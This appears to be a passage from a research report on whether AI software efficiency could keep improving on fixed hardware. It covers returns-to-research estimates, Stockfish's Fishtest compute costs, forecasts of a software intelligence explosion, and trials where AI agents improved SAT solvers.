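Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the case that progress needs larger individual training runs. Epoch AI had already noticed that capabilities were improving without much growth in training computing. The statement is much weaker evidence that progress could continue with a fixed total amount of computing, because Anthropic's spending on computing grew about fourfold a year over the same period, and Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

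### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is the nearest thing in AI to a chess match on an old computer. Contestants train a small language model on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text as quickly as possible. Keller Jordan started the contest in 2024 from Andrej Karpathy's code for reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to reach that loss. Contestants had cut the time to about three minutes by January 2025 and have lowered it further since. AI agents now attempt the task as well.

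Going from 45 minutes to three is a 15-fold speedup, or nearly four doublings in under eight months. Neither the hardware nor the target changed, so the figure needs no correction for faster chips or larger models. The gains came from many separate changes, including rotary embeddings, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of text) called Muon, and less precise arithmetic in part of the network.

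The speedrun's 15-fold gain in eight months is much faster than the gain of about 20-fold in 11 years that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, but the speedrun measures time, while they count operations. Keeping the GPUs busier, or using arithmetic they can do faster, reduces the time but not the number of operations. Some of the speedup comes from adapting to hardware, since the low-precision arithmetic relies on a feature of recent chips. The starting code was also written to be clear and faithful to GPT-2, so the first contestants had easy savings to find.

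Each attempt takes only minutes, so contestants can also tune their programs to one target in a way that is impractical for anyone training a large model. SAT developers similarly tune their solvers to formulas from past competitions. Developers have since used Muon in much larger models, which is encouraging, but for most of the other changes, only a larger training run can show whether they still reduce the computing needed.

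## What a doubling of research effort has bought

A speedup factor measures how much software improved, but not how much work the improvement took. If two fields improve at the same yearly rate, but one has a constant number of researchers while the other's workforce doubles every year, extra labour would probably help the first field more. Judging what abundant AI labour could do on fixed hardware therefore requires comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort.

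In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made this comparison for five kinds of software. Forecasts of what automated AI research could achieve have since relied heavily on their results.

### The Jones equation

They used an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across an economy:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

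For software, the symbols have these meanings:

- $A$ is the efficiency of the software, which doubles when a program needs half as much computing for the same result.
- $\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}$ is the growth rate of efficiency over time $t$.
- $I$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, progress is only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
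- $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If it is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce.
- $\theta$ is a constant that depends on the units.

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant too, so the rise in $I^{\lambda}$ has to offset the fall in $A^{-\beta}$. With $g_A$ and $g_I$ for the growth rates of efficiency and effort, this means that

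$$\beta g_A = \lambda g_I, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

The ratio $r$ measures the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of effort. If $r$ is 2, a workforce that grows 5% a year can sustain efficiency growth of about 10% a year. If the workforce stops growing, progress continues but keeps slowing. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.

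### When the software does the research

If AI systems do all the research on a frozen compute stock $c$, effort is $I = cA$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

As efficiency rises, growth speeds up if $r$ is above 1, which means $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, and slows down if $r$ is below 1. Researchers call this kind of self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

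Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both outcomes in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, an AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four systems write in four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish in six weeks, and later doublings come faster. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite eight months from the start. The dividing line between the two outcomes is $r = 1$, where the number of papers needed doubles each time.

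With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta$ is $1/r$, so a 100-fold gain in efficiency changes the growth rate by a factor of $100^{1 - 1/r}$. The last column below assumes that efficiency is at first growing fast enough to double every six months:

| $r$ | Growth rate after a 100-fold gain, compared with the first rate | Time to reach the 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.39 times | 5.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 3.3 years |
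| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 1.7 years |

At $r = 1.5$, efficiency would become infinite after about 2.2 years, so the equation must fail before then. At $r = 0.83$, progress slows but still produces a 100-fold gain within six years. Whether $r$ is above or below 1 therefore matters a great deal in the long run, but much less for the first few doublings.

### Stockfish, the best-documented case

Stockfish is the only one of the five kinds of software with a detailed record of both efficiency and effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used 255 measurements of efficiency, converted from Elo gains, and measured effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's volunteers completed each day on their shared network. The best fit was $\lambda = 0.392$ and $\beta = 0.476$, which gives $r \approx 0.83$ with a standard error of 0.15. This implies a 95% range of roughly 0.53 to 1.12, so the estimate is not clearly below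 1.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives a very different estimate of $r$, about 2.4, since Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23%. But this shortcut is reliable only if efficiency and effort have settled into steady growth together. With the fitted values, 23% growth in effort would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish's efficiency apparently grew faster than that because many improvements were still easy to find.

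The data provide some evidence that research effort made a difference. If it had made none, including it in the model would have improved the fit this much only about 0.4% of the time. The three researchers also fitted the model with and without effort to the first 80% of the data and tested both versions on the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with effort, a fairly small margin for such a long record.

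The direction of cause and effect is less certain. People may contribute more to an engine when it is improving quickly, and the researchers found no good way to correct for this. The number of tests also reflects the volunteers' computers as much as the developers' labour. The estimate also depends on the doubtful conversion from Elo points to computing.

Despite these problems, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess more weight than the other fields because chess has the best data. The chess estimates also cover the right kind of efficiency for the feedback loop, the computation needed to run a finished program. The estimates for computer vision concern the computation needed for training, and those for reinforcement learning concern how much practice a system needs.

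### Four fields with one growth rate each

For the other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress and the number of people who had published on the subject. The growth in authors below is what their figures imply:

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Growth in authors per year | Median $r$ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | about 9% | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
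| Linear programming | 6.3 years | about 8% | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | about 90% | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | about 60% | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |

Efficiency doubled about eight times as often in computer vision as in linear programming, but the two fields' returns to research effort look similar because the number of vision researchers grew much faster. This supports the view that AI software has improved quickly largely because research on it has expanded quickly.

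The ranges are wide, and they would be wider if they allowed for errors in the method. The researchers started from a very broad prior, which gave $r$ a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and updated it with a single growth rate for each field. A single growth rate can narrow the range for $r$, but it can't show whether the Jones equation fits the field.

The figure for SAT is especially weak. Its two-year doubling time combines Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that software had mattered at least as much as hardware with the usual rule that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. Grace's competition results imply a doubling about every three years, which would reduce the simple ratio of growth rates from 4.2 to 2.8, still well above 1. For linear programming, the number of authors may be a poor measure of effort, since a few companies write the leading solvers and many of the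 authors presumably just use them.

Estimates for other kinds of research vary even more. For the whole US economy, the researchers estimate $r$ at about 0.25, close to the 0.32 that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found earlier. But the number of US researchers and the country's productivity rose so closely together that 66 years of data weren't enough to establish that one affected the other. For computer hardware, Eth and Davidson cite values of $r$ from 5 to 7, which they think may be too high.

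### How forecasters get from 1.4 to 1.2

Eth and Davidson raised these estimates to allow for AI models' new abilities and for better ways to use models that are already trained, which efficiency figures miss. They put $r$ at about 1 to 4 under recent conditions, then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with constant hardware.

Davidson and Tom Houlden made the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of an AI system would.

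| Adjustment | Reason | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Smarter models | Doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of copies | 2.8 |
| Gains after initial training | Fine-tuning and better tools add to efficiency and ability | 4 |
| Limited experiments | The computing available for them stops growing | 3 |
| Fixed scale | Researchers can't find methods that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
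| Fewer easy ideas | Progress before 2030 uses up some of the best ones | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's cut for fixed scale has the clearest basis in data. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months for a fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied their estimate by 9/16. This is close to replacing a measure that includes adaptation to hardware with a measure of progress on an old task.

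Other adjustments rely more on judgement. Davidson and Houlden chose a multiplier of 2 for the value of smarter models, because small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With everything else unchanged, 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, and 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5. When they left out gains in ability and considered only the cost of running models, they estimated 1 to 2, before any cuts for fixed hardware.

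Because of this uncertainty, they used a range for $r$ of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They gave equal probability to equal proportional steps, so 0.6 to 1.2 was as likely as 1.2 to 2.4. This gives a 58% chance that $r$ is above 1. A range with the same proportions but a median of 0.9 would give a 45% chance. Their conclusion that progress would probably accelerate therefore depends on a fairly small difference in the median.

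### Limits to working in parallel

Even with a high $r$, a huge number of AI researchers would speed up progress less than proportionally. Davidson and Houlden set $\lambda$ at 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, and attribute half of software progress to labour and half to computing for experiments. These assumptions give an exponent of 0.3 for parallel labour, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23% faster.

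Making each researcher think faster helps more than adding researchers, because it adds no duplication. Suppose 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast. In this model, the extra numbers speed up progress by a factor of $30^{0.3} \approx 2.8$ and the extra speed by $30^{0.5} \approx 5.5$. Together, they make progress about 15 times as fast with 900 times the labour. After comparing this result with other evidence, Davidson and Houlden used a more cautious median speedup of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32. In one survey, five AI researchers gave answers that implied about a tenfold speedup in software progress.

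The same limits weaken the feedback loop in both directions, so an explosion would take longer to build up and a slowdown would be gentler. With an exponent of 0.3 instead of 1, a 100-fold efficiency gain at $r = 1.5$ raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4.6. At $r = 0.83$, the same gain lowers the growth rate to 0.75 of its initial level instead of 0.39.

Some work can't happen in parallel, because experiments take time to finish and some ideas depend on the results of earlier ones. The Jones equation has no such limit, so with enough researchers it would allow any amount of progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits how much progress extra researchers can add at once, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

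Training a new model also often takes months. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of making the next model better. When Davidson and Houlden included this in their simulations, the probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points.

### How far software could improve

Returns to research must eventually fall, because no software could make a pocket calculator as capable as a human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI able to automate AI research would still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from the limits of training efficiency. They assume such a system would take about 10^28 operations to train, compared with perhaps 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Allowing for error, training efficiency could therefore improve by two to six orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people do.

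The other four to ten factors of ten come from possible improvements on human learning. The brain may have far too little experience for its size, and correcting this could be worth a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better lessons might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Multiplying all the high guesses gives about 14 factors of ten, which the forecast reduces to ten because some of the gains may overlap. The largest well-documented gain it cites is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, so the distance to the limits is the weakest part of the forecast.

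In their simulations, $r$ falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2 and training efficiency can still rise by 11 orders of magnitude, $r$ drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, on that logarithmic scale. Efficiency has then risen about 70-fold, and progress begins to slow.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI will make at least three years' worth of progress in a single year, measured at the recent pace, and about a 20% chance that it will make ten years' worth. The recent pace includes gains from both hardware and software, so to match three years of it, software alone would have to increase effective compute about a thousandfold. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

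Progress could be rapid even without an explosion. In an example from Eth and Davidson, $r$ is 0.7 and software's first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### Spillovers and poor data

Ho and Parker Whitfill later criticized estimates of this kind, including Ho's own. One of their objections is that ideas spread between fields. Transformers, for example, use connections between layers that researchers had developed for computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the effort behind language models. A count of all AI papers, however, would include a lot of irrelevant work.

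The choice of which researchers to count can change $r$ considerably. Suppose efficiency grows 30% a year, the narrow group of researchers working directly on a problem also grows 30% a year, and the broader field grows 10%. Dividing efficiency growth by researcher growth gives an $r$ of 1 for the narrow group and 3 for the broader field. Narrow groups often start small and grow quickly, which makes their returns look low.

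Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort inside a company. Each year from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while by their estimate training efficiency improved threefold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, these figures give an $r$ of about 0.96, even before any reduction for the fixed supply of computing for experiments. But this measure leaves out academic research, whose ideas OpenAI also used. Effort probably grew more slowly outside the company, so including it would raise the estimate.

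The rate of software progress is just as uncertain. Replacing the threefold yearly gain with the sixfold one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would raise the OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to about 1.6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses of an explosion used overly conservative estimates. It also suggests that most software progress may have come from better training data. If so, the number of people publishing new algorithms is a poor measure of the effort behind the gains.

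Jones's equation may not hold during an intelligence explosion. He designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply research effort by factors of ten within a few years. The usual calculations also treat improving AI as equivalent to running more copies of it, but even an unlimited number of GPT-2 copies would contribute almost nothing to research. Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, would now be more useful than further analysis of the existing data.

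Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the equation could be wrong, but consider it more plausible than the main alternatives. They point out that for several decades the costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a fairly steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. This pattern is similar, but it reflects manufacturing experience as well as research, so it supports the equation only indirectly.

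### Separating ability from numbers

Many weak researchers can't always replace a good one, but under the Jones equation, a large enough group of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) addresses this problem by dividing research into tasks and tracking both the share of tasks that AI can do and how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing.

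AI's ability and efficiency both have to improve. If AI can do half the research tasks, even unlimited AI labour would make research only about six times as productive as humans working alone, given the paper's estimate of how well some tasks can make up for others. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Greater ability without greater efficiency also fails, because the fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

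The model therefore has two returns to research effort, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimated the returns in ability from METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. For efficiency, he used existing estimates of software progress.

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
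| Returns in ability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of them, so improving AI researchers' efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle than improving their ability. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which could also limit progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the ability to readily replace computing power with labour in research as a separate condition for an explosion.

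Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also gives about a 50% chance that improvements in software alone would keep progress accelerating. It gives about 65% for the feedback loop from better chip technology and about 80% for the one from greater chip production, but neither loop could operate with a frozen compute stock. The agreement with Tadepalli is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters in this area use many of the same estimates of software progress.

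More dramatic results usually depend on feedback from the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and finds runaway growth within six years. But part of the feedback in the model comes from higher output funding more research, so the result doesn't directly apply to a world where nobody can add hardware.

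In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and all the other inputs together account for 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

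## How much computing the research itself used

Most estimates of returns to research effort count the researchers but not their computers, and version-swap experiments don't count the computers used to develop the newer software. If growth in development computing produced many of the past gains, researchers with a fixed amount of computing power would find new gains more slowly than the past record suggests.

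### How Stockfish tests a change

Stockfish's developers test nearly every change to the engine's play by playing the new version against the old one on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. A good change might add 2 Elo points, which raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.3%. Such a small difference is hard to distinguish from chance, so each test takes tens of thousands of games.

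Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* calls the most important process in modern engine development. The number of games depends on the results. The developers choose two possible gains, $e_0$ and $e_1$, such as 0 and 2 points. As results come in, Fishtest calculates how much more probable they would be if the change were worth $e_1$ than if it were worth $e_0$. The change passes when this ratio reaches 19 to 1 and fails when it reaches 1 to 19. A change worth exactly $e_0$ then has about a 5% chance of passing, and one worth exactly $e_1$ about a 5% chance of failing. Tests of clearly good or bad changes end sooner than tests of borderline ones.

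According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change normally has to pass two tests. Each engine gets ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move in the first test, and six times as long in the second. The two limits are 0 and 2 points in the first test and 0.5 and 2.5 in the second. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that these are normalized Elo points, a unit chosen so that the length of a test doesn't depend on how often the engines draw.

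If the true gain $e$ is well above the midpoint of the two limits, the average number of games is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{2.94\,s^2}{(e_1 - e_0)\left(e - \frac{e_0 + e_1}{2}\right)}$$

where 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19 and $s$ is the random spread of a single game's result. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) includes a test that supplies the missing numbers. After 55,742 games the margin of error was 1.5 ordinary Elo points, or 2.9 normalized ones. This makes $s$ about 350, and a gain of 2 ordinary points about 4 normalized ones. The first test should then take about 60,000 games and the second about 72,000, so a 2-Elo gain needs around 130,000 games in all.

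Real tests are this size. The change behind that May 2026 example passed its two tests after 78,172 and 44,360 games. Another change, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250817-2046* (2025), needed 60,796 and 24,914 games. Testing ideas that fail also takes games.

Testing gets more expensive as an engine improves, because the remaining gains are smaller. In the forum discussion *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, a member called Ajedrecista simulated thousands of tests, and another, Michel, confirmed that halving the gap between the two limits quadruples the number of games. Combined with the limits that the Chess Programming Wiki recommends, this gives:

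| Engine | Gap between the limits | Average games for a borderline change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the top 200 | 10 points | 10,000 |
| Top 200 | 5 points | 41,000 |
| Top 30 | 3 points | 116,000 |
| Stockfish | 2 points | 255,000 (from Michel's formula) |

The last column is approximate because the simulations used an older version of the Elo unit. Even so, testing a borderline change to Stockfish takes about 25 times as many games as testing one to a weak engine. Chess improvements are therefore getting harder to find partly because testing them takes more and more computing, and extra programmers would not remove that need.

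### Ten billion games

When Fishtest started in 2013, its author, Gary Linscott, reported in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that it had run on up to six computers at once and played over 400,000 games. By 2023, according to the Stockfish project, it could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores. By November 2026 it had played more than 10.3 billion games and used over 20,900 years of processor time.

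That averages about 750 million games a year over the whole period, enough to keep about 1,500 processors running day and night. The average game took about 64 seconds of processor time, so the 130,000 games for a 2-Elo gain would take one processor about three months.

Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the year after Fishtest began, more than twice the yearly average that Grace found for chess programs. The extra computing probably helped a lot, but Fishtest also made it easier for new programmers to contribute, so the computing doesn't explain the whole gain.

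A programmer in 1995 who played test games lasting the same number of seconds would have needed the same three months of processor time per change. But the engine would have searched far fewer positions, so the tests would have selected changes that work in shallow searches. The Pentium in Hippke's records searched 6,200 positions a second, while a computer is now too slow for Fishtest if it searches fewer than 540,000 a second on each thread. Searching as many positions as today's tests do would have taken that Pentium at least 87 times as long, or more than 20 years for one 2-Elo gain.

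Training the neural networks also takes computing. For version 19, Stockfish's developers trained them on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored again by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero. At 6,200 positions a second, the old Pentium would need half a year just to process 100 billion positions once with Stockfish 8's much simpler evaluation. That excludes the computing used to train Leela, which Stockfish's developers didn't have to do themselves.

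### What the estimates of research effort count

Each completed test on Fishtest requires both a programmer with an idea and volunteers with computers. *Estimating Idea Production* measures research effort in chess by counting these tests, so its estimate of $r$, about 0.83, describes what happens when labour and computing grow together. If thousands of AI programmers joined the project but nobody added a computer, the number of tests could hardly rise unless the tests became shorter. Computing already seems scarce, since the Stockfish project asks contributors not to run too many tests at once.

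For SAT and linear programming, the same survey measures research effort only by the number of authors, which leaves out computing. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that this kind of measure can miss growth in the computing used for experiments. If each researcher had kept the same number of machines, the machines had become 16% faster a year (the rate Koch and colleagues measured), and computing had accounted for half of research effort, then effort would have grown nearly twice as fast as the number of authors. The estimate of $r$ would fall from 3.5 to about 1.9 for SAT and from 1.1 to about 0.6 for linear programming.

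Solver developers need a lot of computing because they have to try each idea on hundreds of problems. The winner of the 2025 SAT competition would have needed about six days on one core to run on all 400 formulas, with two-thirds of that time spent on formulas it failed to solve. An automatic tuning program that tried 100 combinations of settings on the full set would need about 1.7 years of processor time, though it could reduce this by abandoning poor settings early.

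MILP tests take even longer. Bixby's 2007 comparison allowed up to 30,000 seconds for each of 1,892 problems, so testing a single version of CPLEX could have taken up to 657 days of machine time. By his figures, machines became 1,600 times faster between 1988 and 2004. The same calculations could have taken nearly 3,000 years on a 1988 computer, so developers at that time had to judge their ideas on fewer and smaller problems.

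### Whether labour can replace computing

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep costs down will use $2^{\sigma}$ times as much computing per worker. With $K$ for research computing, $L$ for labour and $\gamma$ for the weight on computing, economists usually write research effort as

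$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}} + (1 - \gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma - 1}}$$

At $\sigma = 1$ this becomes $K^{\gamma} L^{1 - \gamma}$. If the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight, adding labour without adding computing multiplies research effort as follows:

| $\sigma$ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
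| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of computing limits research effort however many researchers there are. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of computing.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, gives the conditions for a software intelligence explosion, which depend on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the usual condition applies and $r$ must exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $r$ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, each improvement must make the next one easier to find. If that were true, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves, which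 Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from how the amount of research computing per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and combined data on staff numbers, wages, GPU rental prices and estimated training compute.

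Their first version used the raw amount of computing and gave $\sigma = 2.58$, so labour and computing looked like strong substitutes. The second version measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning experiments about as large as a leading model's training run, and gave $\sigma = -0.10$. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

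The same records can support both answers, as an invented example shows. A company has 100 researchers and enough computing for ten frontier experiments. Some years later, computing costs a tenth as much, and the company buys 400 times as much of it for the same 100 researchers. If we measure the input in computing, the company seems very willing to switch to it as it gets cheaper. But if frontier models have also become 400 times as large, the company can still run only ten frontier experiments, and each costs 40 times as much as before. Measured in experiments, its use of the input didn't fall at all despite the higher price, as if nothing else could take the experiments' place.

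The two estimates disagree on whether a useful experiment has to grow with the frontier model. Random error doesn't explain the disagreement, because the first estimate stays above 1 and the second below it even with the larger of the standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report.

The first version has better data, but if raw computing were the right measure, including the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. The second version depends heavily on figures for research computing that Whitfill and Wu mostly had to assume. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be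 badly wrong if it did.

The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in the same year. Because research computing is always a third of training computing in these data, the same numbers appear on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why it accounts for 98% of the variation. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question, and the second is weaker than the first.

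### Cutting the returns by a factor of three

Anson Ho and Whitfill used the middle case, $\sigma = 1$, in their criticism of existing estimates. In a competitive market, an input's weight in production should equal its share of spending. They guessed that computing made up 59% to 75% of research spending at AI companies and took two-thirds as a central value. Labour then has a weight of one-third, so doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%.

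If computing stops growing, the returns that matter for an explosion are therefore a third of $r$. This puts all of their estimates for AI below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduced $r$ by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for limited experiments. If they had divided it by three at that step, their final median would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

The cut reverses the earlier growth example with $r = 1.5$, in which a 100-fold gain in efficiency raised the growth rate 4.6-fold. With $\lambda$ cut from 1 to one-third and $\beta$ still two-thirds, $r$ is 0.5 and the growth rate changes by a factor of

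$$100^{\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{3}} = 100^{-\frac{1}{3}} \approx 0.22$$

If efficiency at first doubles every six months, the 100-fold gain takes 7.9 years instead of 1.7.

These figures are based on the same initial pace, but a large AI workforce would also raise it. With a weight of one-third on labour, 1,000 times the labour would make research ten times as fast, ignoring duplicated work. The 100-fold gain would then take about nine and a half months, even though progress slows throughout. A threefold cut is a strong argument against a self-sustaining explosion, but a much weaker one against a large burst of progress.

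The weight of two-thirds is uncertain. When $\sigma$ is 1, computing's share of spending should stay constant however cheap computing becomes. But OpenAI's spending on computing has grown much faster than its staff, so computing's share has probably risen unless pay per employee grew about 60% a year. A weight estimated from today's budgets may be wrong once AI has made research labour thousands of times more abundant.

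### Getting more from each experiment

Better experimental design can save computing. On Fishtest, two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and the software scores the two games as a pair. If an opening favours White, each engine tends to win once and the results cancel out. Stockfish's developers say this method saves a substantial amount of computing. In one published example, scoring the games separately would have left more than twice as much random variation, so the developers would have needed more than twice as many games.

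Researchers could also save computing by choosing their experiments more carefully. If one test in ten leads to an accepted change, even researchers who never tested a bad idea would still need a tenth of the tests. Finding bigger ideas could save much more. By the formula above, a change worth 100 Elo points, about as much as NNUE added, should pass Fishtest's first test in under 1,000 games. But training the NNUE network takes far more computing than those games, so bigger ideas don't always reduce the total.

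Researchers can also save computing by running smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers who can predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run 1,000 experiments with the computing needed for one at full scale. A constant saving like this wouldn't change $\sigma$ or the conditions for an explosion. It would matter more if AI researchers kept getting better at these predictions.

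Stockfish's developers usually try a change in short games first, as a smaller experiment, but the results can mislead them. The May 2026 change passed both of its tests in very long games, but in short games it appeared to weaken the engine by 1.5 points, with a margin of error of the same size. If the developers had followed the usual order, they would probably have rejected the change before playing any long games. Some improvements to neural networks also don't show up at small scale.

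More efficient software can also reduce the computing that experiments need, but only if researchers don't use the savings to pursue larger goals. Fishtest's games last as long as they did before the engine improved, because the developers used the gains to play better chess instead of shortening the tests. AI companies face the same choice. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company can repeat last year's frontier experiment with a tenth of the chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if the company uses as many chips as before to train a better model, a full-scale experiment on the new model takes as much computing as the old one did. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of full-scale experiments would then stay the same, and smaller experiments would help only if their results applied to the newer model.

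## Trials in which AI did the research

Since 2025, several groups have let AI agents improve a program on a fixed set of machines, using a fixed scoring method. These trials come closest to directly testing what abundant research labour can achieve without new hardware. However, people still chose the targets and wrote the tests, and running the agents required computing power in addition to what the tests used.

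### Seventy cycles of a SAT solver

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, describe SATLUTION, a system in which AI agents rewrite entire SAT solvers. They gave it five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes based on the latest results, and another edited the code. The researchers then tested the new version on the competition's 400 formulas, using a cluster of 800 processor nodes that returned results to the agents in about an hour.

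The agents never saw the formulas from 2025, so those provide the fairer test. On the same machines, the solvers compare as follows:

| Solver | 2025 formulas solved, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| SATLUTION's best three | 347, 345 and 344 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (2025 winner) | 334 |
| Kissat-public (2025 runner-up) | 331 |

The agents' best solver left 53 formulas unsolved, 20% fewer than the human winner's 66. On the SAT Museum's 2022 formulas, human developers' solvers solved about seven more each year between 2008 and 2021, so a lead of 13 looks like roughly two years of ordinary progress. The comparison is loose because the two sets of formulas differ. Luck also explains part of the lead, since the agents' top three solvers were the best of many similar versions, although all three solved at least ten more formulas than the winner.

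Testing took little compute. The 2025 winner would need about six days on one core for 400 formulas, so 70 rounds at that speed would take roughly 14 months of processor time. Stockfish's developers would use as much to test fewer than five changes worth 2 Elo points each. Agents working on a chess engine would therefore probably have far more ideas than they had the compute to test.

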